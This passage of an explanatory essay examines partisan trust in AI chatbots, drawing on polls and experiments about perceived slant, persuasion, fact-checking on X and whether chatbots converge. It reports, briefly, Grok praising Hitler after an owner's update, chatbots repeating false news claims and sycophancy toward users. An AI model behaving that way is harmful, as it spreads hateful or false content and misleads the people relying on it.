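The few available figures by party show Republicans slightly more open than Democrats to using chatbots for politics. In the Weidenbaum Center survey, the share using chatbots for political information was three points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,000 people in which 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. Each gap could be due to chance, and two polls would point the same way half the time even if the parties were identical. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15%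 of the 1,892 registered voters polled by Change Research in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan to do so.

Estimates of how many people used AI for the 2026 midterm elections differ far more between polls than between parties. In mid-October, Pew found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In AP-NORC's September poll, 21% had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot.

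The 13-point gap is too large to be sampling error, because the margins of error were 1.5 points for Pew and 2.9 for AP-NORC. Timing can't explain it either, since Pew asked later, when more voters should have been looking things up.

The difference probably comes from the wording. AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, some of whom will never have done so. It also asked about "AI", while Pew asked about AI chatbots. Someone who types a candidate's name into Google and reads the AI-written summary above the results has used AI but may not think of it as a chatbot. According to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), 77% of adults come across such summaries at least sometimes.

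The size of the gap on particular tasks fits this explanation. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists why the 427 people in Pew's sample who used chatbots for the election did so. Of these, 76% wanted candidates' positions on issues, or about 6% of all adults, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, or about 3% of all adults. AP-NORC's figures for similar tasks were 21% and 10%, both more than three times Pew's, as one would expect if AP-NORC's wording brought in more people whatever the task.

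Both figures can be right because they count different groups. Pew's is closer to the number of people who deliberately consult a chatbot about an election, and it is similar to the roughly 7% who sought out political information in the Weidenbaum Center survey. AP-NORC's is closer to the number whose view of a candidate AI might have influenced. The larger group may matter more for shared beliefs, even though its members choose the source less deliberately.

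Among people in Pew's survey who used chatbots for election information, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere. Checking claims this way helps a divided public only if both sides accept the chatbot's answers. Few people turn to a chatbot first, though. When AP-NORC asked where people go first to check election news, 37% named an internet search and 4% a chatbot.

### How AI could become a partisan issue

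Most people can't directly judge whether an institution is reliable, so many adopt the views of party leaders they already trust. This can strongly affect trust in federal agencies, for example. AP-NORC asked people how much they trusted these agencies for information about the government, and the figures below count everyone who trusted them at least a moderate amount.

| | 2020 (Trump) | 2024 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) |
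|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |

Partisans' trust in the agencies rose when their party held the presidency and fell when it didn't, while independents' trust hardly changed. If the agencies had become much better or worse at their work, independents should have noticed too.

Trust in chatbots has mostly not split along party lines so far, perhaps because neither party's leaders had told supporters what to think of them. The federal government has since given people a reason to see chatbots in party terms. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models (the systems behind chatbots) that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts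 their answers. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders, when asked for pictures of them.

The order covers only what the government buys, and it says that Washington should be hesitant to regulate how models behave in the private market. It could still affect public trust widely, because Trump's supporters heard from him that chatbots lean left. His opponents could conclude that companies seeking federal contracts will bend their chatbots towards his views. The America.gov chatbot, which stopped answering some political questions after contradicting Trump, gave them an example. The order could lower trust in chatbots among supporters of both parties for opposite reasons, in which case a poll like Shin's would again find no gap between them.

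Campaign money could also tie AI companies to a party. The political action committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it favours light national rules for AI over separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both groups back Republicans and Democrats, so the contest is more between parts of the industry than between the parties.

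Personal donations are easier to see as partisan. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump, and an online campaign called QuitGPT cited the gift when it urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Few users are likely to follow campaign finance closely enough to know this, but a party leader or a popular host needs only one such fact to give supporters a reason to distrust a chatbot before they read its answer.

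A lasting partisan divide in trust is less likely for two reasons. Nearly four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, so many people have no party to follow on the issue. Chatbots are also useful for work, school and recipes, so voters who start to distrust them on politics have reasons to keep using them and may still come across political information there.

Republicans and Democrats could also come to trust different chatbots, as they have with cable news channels. A survey about "AI chatbots" in general would miss this divide, because overall trust in chatbots could stay level in both parties.

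## How a chatbot's perceived politics changes trust in it

Republicans and Democrats are unlikely to choose different chatbots unless they think some lean left and others lean right. In a 2025 study, Americans read chatbots' answers to political questions without knowing which company's system had written them, and judged that nearly all the systems leaned left. A chatbot's perceived slant, the political leaning people think it has, can differ from its real leaning. People can form this impression without reading any answers, for instance by hearing a politician complain about "woke AI".

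A chatbot's perceived political slant affects shared beliefs only if it changes how much people trust the chatbot, and if that trust affects whether its arguments persuade them. The evidence that perceived slant changes trust is stronger than the evidence that trust affects persuasion.

### How readers judge slant

For the 2025 ratings, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models, hid the models' names and had people compare the answers in pairs. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each.

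*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, but Republicans saw a stronger one. Readers thought OpenAI's models leaned furthest left, about four times as far as Google's, which they rated closest to neutral.

Most of these questions had no correct answer. When asked whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba answered yes, because human life is always valuable. Its answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and readers saw it as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides, and readers saw it as neutral.

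The researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance and collected new ratings. Readers, especially Republicans, saw less left-wing slant in the neutral answers. They also trusted these answers more, rated them as better and said they were more likely to use the model that wrote them, though Republicans' interest in using the models rose only modestly. The wording of an answer can therefore affect trust even when readers don't know which company's chatbot wrote it.

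*AI's Political Architecture*, on Hall's newsletter freesystems, reports a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers that seemed unslanted highest for quality. Partisans rated answers that favoured their own side higher than other people did, but still below the unslanted ones.

Hall concludes that Americans want neutral answers more than flattering ones. That may give them too much credit, because people often fail to notice a slant they share. A Democrat who opposes the death penalty might find Alibaba's answer sensible and so call it both unslanted and good. The results from the neutral instructions are safer evidence, because in that test the researchers changed the answers.

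Neutrality also has a drawback when one side is right. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini left the choice to the user. Google quickly fixed that answer, but a company that trains its chatbot to sound balanced will have to decide many less obvious cases. As with the climate chatbot Infobot, the company may win sceptics' trust by making weak claims look respectable.

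### Fit between user and chatbot

*When AI is (not) in your camp* covers five experiments and surveys of 3,293 people in the United States and Germany, all with plans registered in advance. Conservatives trusted conservative chatbots more, and liberals trusted liberal ones more, probably because people saw a chatbot that shared their politics as similar to themselves. When two of the studies changed how similar the chatbot seemed, people who saw it as more similar trusted it more and were keener to use it.

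Trust in a chatbot that seems to share one's politics resembles particularized trust, the trust people keep for those like themselves. Someone might have little trust in a stranger's chatbot, but one whose answers matched their views on taxes and immigration could seem more like a member of their church.

The last of the five studies included a donation task with real consequences, in which the chatbot's recommendation influenced people who didn't know the charity. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it makes sense that advice would most influence people who have no opinion of their own.

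Trusting a chatbot more when it shares your views seems to conflict with Hall's finding that people prefer unslanted answers. The experiments in *Artificial Ideologies* suggest how both can be true. In the first, 483 people talked to an AI assistant that was either neutral or shared their views on politics, race or gender. They thought the assistant that agreed with them was more objective, and this statistically accounted for their greater willingness to let it make decisions. So people who want an impartial chatbot may choose a partisan one because they think it is more objective.

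Trust gained this way doesn't always make people easier to persuade. Conservatives in that experiment responded especially strongly to an assistant that shared their views on politics or race. In the second experiment, 636 people talked to an aligned or neutral AI. It then argued against their position on a local zoning measure before they voted. Liberals who received its recommendation were less likely to support the measure, but it didn't affect conservatives.

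People also judge AI by whether they like its conclusion. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, ran three experiments with 804 people. Participants read about systems that search records for signs of prejudice. One system flagged a loan manager who was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. Another flagged a judge who ruled against companies in pollution cases far more often than average. People trusted a system more when its verdict suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for participants' general attitude to AI.

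Liu and Moore described narrow pattern-finding software, which had no personality or brand for people to react to. With an ordinary chatbot, the effect of the source is hard to separate from the effect of its conclusions, because users who think ChatGPT leans left usually got that idea partly from answers they disliked.

### Warning people that ChatGPT opposes their party

To test whether perceived slant *causes* people to resist a chatbot, researchers have to change the perception without changing the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026.

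They began by looking for beliefs that most academic economists reject. Participants chose between pairs of statements and rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). The researchers tested six such beliefs:

- The government should cut spending in hard times, as a household would.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
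- An immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Of the people first recruited, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of these. Each participant then discussed one with ChatGPT, which wrote three replies. The researchers told ChatGPT to be as persuasive as possible but not to invent evidence.

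Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random. One group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, with no mention of a direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. The fourth group saw the same warning as the third, along with details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

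Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticized their party. All of these details were true, so someone can persuade either party that ChatGPT is against it without lying.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on the five-point scale among people who saw the blank screen and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter warning reduced persuasion by 23% (9% to 35%), so the material about Altman may have added nothing. The share of people who dropped the belief or adopted the economists' view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

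People who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party still changed their views nearly three-quarters as much as people who hadn't. Even at the top of the interval for the reduction in persuasion, they would have changed their views 60% as much. More than one in five of those who had read about the bias abandoned the belief entirely after three short exchanges with ChatGPT.

The true loss could be somewhat larger than 28%, because everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT. The experiment included only people who had just expressed a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a weaker answer the second time without talking to it. If that accounted for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT would have moved the blank-screen group by only 1.00 point, and the same 0.34-point loss would be 34% of its effect.

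The general warning about bias had no detectable effect. It was probably too vague to use, since it gave people no reason to think the errors would hurt their side. Similar disclaimers under a chatbot's answers may do little to protect people from political persuasion.

#### How people resisted

People who read the strongest warning wrote more. If distrust had led them to ignore the chatbot, they would have typed short replies. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the more argumentative one, with about 30 comparisons per transcript. People who had read the strongest warning argued more, but they weren't clearly more dismissive.

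The warnings seem to have made people defend their position, but the chatbot could still answer their objections, which may be why so much of its influence survived. People who had read the strongest warning were also about a fifth of a standard deviation less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT, whereas outside an experiment people can choose not to. If distrust mostly keeps people from asking a chatbot at all, this experiment understates the effect of distrust.

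The strongest warning lowered general trust in chatbots by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the warnings worked about as well on people who had trusted AI beforehand as on those who hadn't. The warning seems to have changed how people treated one source's arguments on one subject, while barely changing their opinion of chatbots in general. A poll on trust in chatbots might therefore miss much of the effect.

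#### Who resisted

Republicans in the blank-screen group were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. After the warnings, the two parties were about equally likely to think so. ChatGPT's persuasiveness seemed to fall more among Democrats, perhaps because the claim was newer to them, but that difference could easily be due to chance. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no reliable difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people who said they knew a lot about the topic and people who didn't.

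These comparisons divide the sample into small groups, so they could have missed real differences of moderate size. The experiment also had no group who read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so we don't know whether that would increase persuasion as much as reading that it was biased against their party reduced it.

In real life, people hear warnings about chatbots from party leaders and radio hosts for years, which could make those warnings more powerful than one paragraph from a researcher. But people also use chatbots for years, and someone who gets good help with a tax return every spring may stop believing the warnings.

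### When a chatbot's politics matters less

In some experiments, politics played a smaller role. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots set up to lean left or right. The left-leaning chatbot drew on outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones*, and the right-leaning one on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. In the first of two experiments, people rated eight headlines and then checked four with each chatbot. They saw examples of each chatbot's sources beforehand, and coloured badges marked each citation as left or right.

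Both chatbots raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the user's politics were opposed to the chatbot's. Whether their politics matched made a difference only for true headlines that were politically distant from the user. For instance, a Democrat checking a true story that pleased Republicans gained less trust in it if the chatbot seemed Republican. This is reasonable, because a partisan source's support for its own side's story is weaker evidence than its support for the other side's.

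People also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion. Resistance to a chatbot can therefore protect people from being misled as well as keep them from the truth. The 28% loss in the ChatGPT experiment would have been a benefit if the arguments had been false.

DiGiuseppe and Robison probably found a larger effect than He et al. because they told people outright that the chatbot was biased against them. He et al. let people infer the chatbot's politics from its sources, which they could inspect for each claim. Checking one headline with a chatbot also threatens a person's views less than having the chatbot try to change their mind about immigration.

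In other studies, people discounted AI advice whether or not it agreed with them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi paid 76 participants in Rome to sort true news from false. In the last round, they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely each item was to be true. They ignored weak estimates whether or not these suited their politics, a pattern Manghi calls non-selective partial mistrust.

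Participants' own errors did follow their politics, as they tended to accept false news that suited them and reject true news that didn't. This tendency was stronger in the round with AI estimates, but the increase may have had another cause, because every participant did the rounds in the same order and the news items differed between rounds. The sample was also small, and participants knew nothing about the AI's politics, so Manghi's result doesn't contradict the studies of fit.

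Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, tested whether AI could serve as a neutral alternative to partisan media. They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts and asked which headline in each pair was more trustworthy and which they would rather read. The posts varied at random in five ways, including the source (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News") and the stated author (a person, an AI or nobody). This design, a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices when several vary at once.

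People rated news from AI as badly as news from outlets on the opposing political side, both for trust and for willingness to read it. The prediction was that it would rank above those outlets but below ones that shared the reader's politics. The result held for polarizing and ordinary issues, and for people with different attitudes to AI and the media.

Part of that penalty may be because "AI News" was an unfamiliar name, while every participant had heard of the channels it was competing with. Participants also read that it published stories without any human involvement, whereas people who ask a chatbot a question have chosen to hear its answer. Even so, AI's belonging to neither party is not a good reason to expect partisans to accept it as a referee. Those who trust it least may not read enough to find out how it treats their side.

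### Do partisans choose different chatbots?

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use a chatbot, as the Pew figures showed. But 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, according to *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026). The gap disappeared once Bloom and Makridis accounted for education, industry and occupation. The same factors could also make the parties differ in which chatbots they use, since some come with office software and others with social media.

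The table shows the share of American adults who use each of the main chatbots. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) covers those who ever use them, and Ipsos (2026) covers those who had used them in the past week, out of 2,021 adults.

| Chatbot | Ever use, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Used in past week, March 2026 (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
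| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |

Grok is the best-known chatbot with a conservative reputation, but it has too few users to include most Republicans. In Pew's sample, 45% of adults were Republicans or leaned that way. Even if every Grok user were one of them, only about 18% of Republicans would use it. If Republicans were three times as likely as Democrats to use it, about 13% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats would.

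ChatGPT is the most used chatbot among both Republicans and Democrats. EMI Research Solutions' *From I've Heard of That to I Use It* reports that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used it in the past 30 days, and that chatbots ranked in the same order in both parties. These figures are higher than Pew's, so EMI's respondents probably use chatbots more than most people do. Republicans and Democrats were also about equally familiar with smaller brands. In EMI's *Who Knows Generative AI?*, 18% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats were familiar with Grok, and 19% of each with Claude.

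Grok's recent growth doesn't look especially political either. Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* (2026) reports that between January and May, Grok gained users with household incomes under $50,000 and lost users with incomes over $100,000. People came to associate it more with chatting when bored and less with researching a topic.

#### Sorting on X

Partisans do choose different chatbots when they want to check a political claim in public. On X, the social network that Musk owns, users can tag Grok or Perplexity, an AI search company's chatbot, under a post to ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* covers all 1,671,841 such requests made in English between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

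This is sorting by brand, often on political subjects. Overall usage figures would not show this sorting if a Republican asked ChatGPT for recipes and Grok about the border. But X users who check claims in public are unusual, and only 2% of adults in the Ipsos poll had used Perplexity in the past week.

The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 1,592 Americans read fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. So a chatbot's name can divide people over the same answer, but only if the name already has political associations.

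In late summer 2025, Grok's reputation may have had little to do with its answers. Hall's readers, rating anonymous answers, placed it furthest to the left of the major models in the same months that Republicans on X preferred it. The version on X may have differed from the one Hall tested, and fact-checks aren't the same as opinions on the death penalty. Even so, many conservative users probably chose Grok for its owner and reputation. Its answers may have shifted since then. When researchers forced it to pick midterm candidates in 2026, it chose the Republican 92% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

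#### What sorting like cable news would look like

Conservatives and liberals watch different cable news channels, and each side distrusts the other's. Comparing chatbots to cable news would be fair only if conservatives and liberals also used different chatbots and distrusted the other side's.

Pollsters could measure how far Democrats and Republicans differ in their choice of chatbot by asking people which one they mainly use for political questions. They could then apply an index that sociologists use for segregated neighbourhoods, which is the share of one group who would have to switch for the two groups to look alike. As a hypothetical example, suppose 65% of Democrats mainly used ChatGPT, 30% Gemini and 5% Grok, while the shares among Republicans were 60%, 25% and 15%. Ten percent of Republicans would have to switch. If instead 30% of Republicans used ChatGPT, 15% Gemini and 55% Grok,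 half of them would. A split like the second would justify comparing chatbots to cable news, but the usage figures from 2026 are much closer to the first.

Measuring distrust would require asking Republicans and Democrats about each chatbot by name. If most Republicans trusted Grok and distrusted ChatGPT, and most Democrats did the opposite, each side could dismiss the other's evidence even if many people used both chatbots.

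Companies may increase the sorting by offering more partisan products. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how new chatbots on conservative social media sites are dividing the market. Hall sees some benefit in this, because no company would impose its values on everyone, but he worries that people would choose a chatbot that only tells them what they already believe. If all chatbots lean the same way, according to a Manhattan Institute report, people may instead divide into those who trust AI and those who don't.

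Political disputes can also give a chatbot a partisan reputation that its makers didn't seek. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In the EMI survey, Republicans and Democrats were equally familiar with Anthropic's Claude. If Republicans start to avoid it or Democrats start to favour it while its answers stay the same, that would be good evidence that people choose chatbots based on what they hear about the owners.

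## Whether different chatbots give the same answers

If Republicans settled on Grok and Democrats on ChatGPT, the effect on the country's shared beliefs would depend on how differently the two chatbots answer. Chatbots from different companies mostly agree on political claims that the press has covered heavily, but they differ much more on borderline claims and on local details such as voting rules. Even when they agree, they may all be wrong.

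### The case that chatbots bring people together

After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X argued about whether a video showed her trying to run him over, and some asked Grok. It said she wasn't, which displeased many conservatives in the thread. The journalist Dylan Matthews reports in *Pro-social media* that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers, and argues that chatbots are a "converging" medium.

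Matthews distinguishes converging media, which give most people the same picture of the world, from diverging media, which give them different ones. He counts the printing press as diverging because it let readers compare contradictory texts and helped Protestants spread their ideas, and social media because each user sees a different selection of posts. His example of a converging medium is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts, all of which relied on officials and other established figures. He thinks chatbots resemble the networks because they behave much the same for everyone until a user adds context. He calls this a provisional theory, and his main doubt about it is chatbots' sycophancy.

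The philosopher Dan Williams took the idea further in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his claim that chatbots are a "technocratising force", which returns influence to experts after social media had shifted it to the public. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams compares them to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which specialists would assemble the facts and explain them to citizens. Williams considers the thesis highly speculative.

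Matthews and Williams make separate claims. Chatbots could all give the same answer even if experts would give a different one, and that would still bring people's beliefs together.

In The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, Jerusalem Demsas focuses more on who produces the answers. She points out that the printing press also centralized some things, since it made London's English the standard and helped states keep uniform laws and tax records. She expects AI to similarly centralize the supply of information. Users can get a chatbot to argue for almost anything, but a few companies still decide what it learns and how it behaves.

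### Four possible causes

Matthews, Williams and Demsas give four reasons why chatbots should resemble each other: overlapping training data, similar post-training, few suppliers and a commercial need for accuracy.

Companies first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, and these collections overlap. Demsas notes that Google and Meta both trained models on a dataset whose largest sources included Wikipedia, Google Patents and *The New York Times*. Her colleague Kelsey Piper asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek the same 15 questions, and found that all three expressed liberal values, whichever language she used. The overlap in training text may explain this, as well as the left-leaning answers that Hall's readers saw in nearly every company's models.

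Shared training text should matter most for subjects that have been written about a great deal. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, is a good test of this. In June 2026 the researchers asked six chatbots about elections in ten American states. Some were leading questions that contained false or misleading claims, for instance about noncitizen voting or rigged machines. All six chatbots usually refuted these claims, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. The rest were ordinary questions about matters such as identification and postal votes, and the chatbots' shares of accurate and complete answers ranged from 61% to 89%. Thousands of articles discuss voting machines, but a state's new identification rule may appear on only a handful of web pages. A chatbot has to find those pages and read them correctly,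 and companies build their search tools differently.

Post-training is the later stage in which companies adjust a model's behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Demsas argues that companies train their models towards mainstream expert opinion, and that their methods are similar because a few thousand researchers move between the same firms. The results aren't very uniform, though, since Hall's readers saw a much stronger slant in OpenAI's models than in Google's. A company can also change its post-training at any time.

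The third cause is that few companies can afford the computing power to train a leading model. These companies now also reach people who never open a chatbot, through the AI summaries in search results. Demsas cites a Pew study from March 2025 in which people were half as likely to click on a link when a summary appeared. In a study from early 2026, summaries cut clicks to other sites by 38%. More people therefore depend on a few companies' answers. But having few suppliers doesn't guarantee similar answers, as the differences among American cable news channels show. The three television networks sounded alike partly because none had much to gain from being different. A company that wants conservative customers might now see an advantage in offering a conservative chatbot.

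The commercial argument is that chatbot companies need accuracy more than social media companies do. Hvylya attributes a version of it to Williams. A law firm will stop paying for a model that invents court cases, whereas a social media company earns money from attention whether or not the posts are true.

Despite this pressure, chatbots haven't become steadily more accurate on news. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at more than 28%, based on tests of 11 chatbots on ten false claims then circulating online.

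Customers can reward accuracy only when they notice mistakes, and they notice faulty code much sooner than a wrong answer about politics. Commercial pressure should therefore improve chatbots' code faster than their political answers.

### Burn-Murdoch's test

The journalist John Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested the idea for the Financial Times in March 2026. He used data on policy preferences from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. As James Rosen-Birch describes the method in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had a language model play the part of users, gave half of them political views taken from the survey, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated where each simulated user ended up:

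final position = 0.8 × user's first position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

In other words, he assumed a weight of advice of 0.2 for everybody.

All the chatbots moved hardliners on both sides away from the extremes. Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. The pattern held after Burn-Murdoch accounted for partisans choosing different chatbots, and when the chatbots knew the user's politics.

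A made-up example shows how much of this comes from the formula. Suppose two hardliners stand at 5 and 95 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). If both talk to a centre-left chatbot at 40, they end up at 12 and 84, so the gap between them falls from 90 points to 72. If both talk to a centre-right chatbot at 60, they end up at 16 and 88, again 72 points apart. If the left-winger uses the centre-left chatbot and the right-winger uses the centre-right one, they end up at 12 and 88, which is 76 points apart.

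The formula moves hardliners towards the centre whenever the chatbot's position is more moderate than theirs, whatever it says. The empirical finding is that the chatbots' positions were more moderate on every platform. Partisans could therefore choose different chatbots and still move somewhat closer together, provided they listen to them.

Rosen-Birch's strongest objection is to the 20% figure. Burn-Murdoch took it from an experiment in which researchers had instructed chatbots to persuade people, which companies don't normally do. If the true figure were 5%, the 90-point gap would shrink only to about 86. Rosen-Birch also objects that one model's response to another is poor evidence of how people respond, particularly because models tend to be agreeable, and that many people won't accept a chatbot's view on a contentious subject.

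His claim that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is less fair, since the article reports a check for it. But the check used simulated users, and a user who states their politics once may affect a chatbot less than one who talks to it for months.

Burn-Murdoch also looked at conspiracy theories, such as rigged elections and a link between vaccines and autism. People who post on social media are more likely than the general public to believe these theories, but chatbots almost never endorsed them.

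### Checking claims on X

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, compares Grok's and Perplexity's public fact-checks of the same posts on X. The two chatbots agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a post true and the other false. In the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply.

Professional fact-checkers also disagree often, which makes agreement of 53% less surprising. On a sample of 100 posts, they agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, while Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. A later version of the study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), covers 1,555,275 requests and a new sample of 188 posts. In that sample, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Much of the disagreement between chatbots therefore probably comes from posts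 that are hard to classify.

Wack and Warren found that a Perplexity model usually agreed with Grok on claims that Grok had rated true or false. They collected requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. They then asked the Perplexity model about 600 of the requests. Where Perplexity could reach a judgement, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Of the claims that Grok had rated as mixed, Perplexity rated 100 accurate and 67 inaccurate.

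Another test seems to show far more disagreement. Particle News reports that Lenz Research asked five systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate 1,000 claims as "true", "mostly true", "misleading" or "false". All five gave the same rating to only 328 of the claims.

However, requiring all five systems to agree is a demanding standard. Suppose each claim has one most common verdict and each system independently gives it 80% of the time. All five will then agree on only about a third of the claims (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), though any two will match on about two-thirds. It is more worrying that on 343 claims, at least two systems were two or more categories apart, as when one chose "true" and another "misleading". People who ask different chatbots about a disputed claim will quite often get different answers.

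### Owners and governments

If similar training makes chatbots alike, an owner who wants a different chatbot has to work against that training. In July 2025, xAI updated Grok so that it would not avoid "politically incorrect" claims and would assume that media opinions were biased. Within days, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and the company had to reverse many of the changes.

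Demsas concludes from this that it is hard to move a model away from the liberal text it learned from. Even after these efforts, one analysis found Grok 4 slightly further left than Claude. *The New York Times* found that Grok had moved right on government and the economy but not on social questions.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that Grok's owner has since had more success. Burn-Murdoch placed it on the centre-right. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* describes tests by the company Forum AI in which Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present facts with a leftward tone and Grok with a rightward one. In the midterm test mentioned earlier, Grok mostly picked Republicans. The tests measured different things, so they can't show how fast Grok changed, but all three put it to the right of its rivals.

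Grok's answers on factual disputes have changed less. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, Grok and the other five chatbots refuted false claims about elections at a high rate. Many of Musk's followers also disliked Grok's answer about the Minneapolis shooting. An owner may find it easier to change a chatbot's opinions than to make it deny what most of its sources report.

A company that owns a chatbot could change the sources that other chatbots use. xAI runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its chatbot, Grok, writes. PolitiFact (2025) notes that Grokipedia, unlike Wikipedia, has no feature that shows readers what edits have been made. If other chatbots begin to rely on Grokipedia, xAI could alter what several of them say, and readers would have trouble finding out.

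Governments can control chatbots too. China requires those offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek is well known for refusing questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. But in Burn-Murdoch's test, DeepSeek behaved much like GPT and Gemini, and it refuted false claims about American elections. Neither result is good evidence against state control, because the Chinese government has little reason to care what a chatbot says about those elections. A proper test would ask about subjects that a government censors, in the language of the people it governs.

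The America.gov chatbot has pulled back from answering political questions, which may be a milder case. A government that only withholds answers leaves some people without answers that others get, but it doesn't make chatbots contradict each other.

### The same question in different words

Matthews's claim that chatbots behave the same for everyone applies to people who ask the same thing. In practice, people word their questions differently and include different details about themselves.

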